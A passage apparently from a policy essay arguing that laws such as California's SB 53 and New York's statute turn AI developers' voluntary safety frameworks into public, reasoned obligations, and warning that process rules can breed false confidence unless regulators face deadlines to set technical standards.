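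A legal duty also keeps companies from quietly dropping a voluntary practice. Voluntary use of SEMS offshore fell sharply in the years before the law required it. When California passed SB 53, its legislature noted that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. Under the state laws, a developer can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give a reason.

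The records can also help governments write better rules. If the published frameworks and audit reports show that most developers use the same test for dangerous biological knowledge, a regulator can require that test. New York's office already has the power to write rules, including on what developers must report after an incident.

The main argument against a process requirement is that it can create false confidence. Legislators may think they have dealt with the danger, and a developer can cite a clean audit to oppose stricter rules. Southwest used risk assessments to keep flying aircraft that did not meet existing standards. An AI developer could use its safety framework to argue that standards are unnecessary. A process law is therefore more useful if it sets a deadline for the regulator to propose specific technical requirements or explain publicly why it still cannot.
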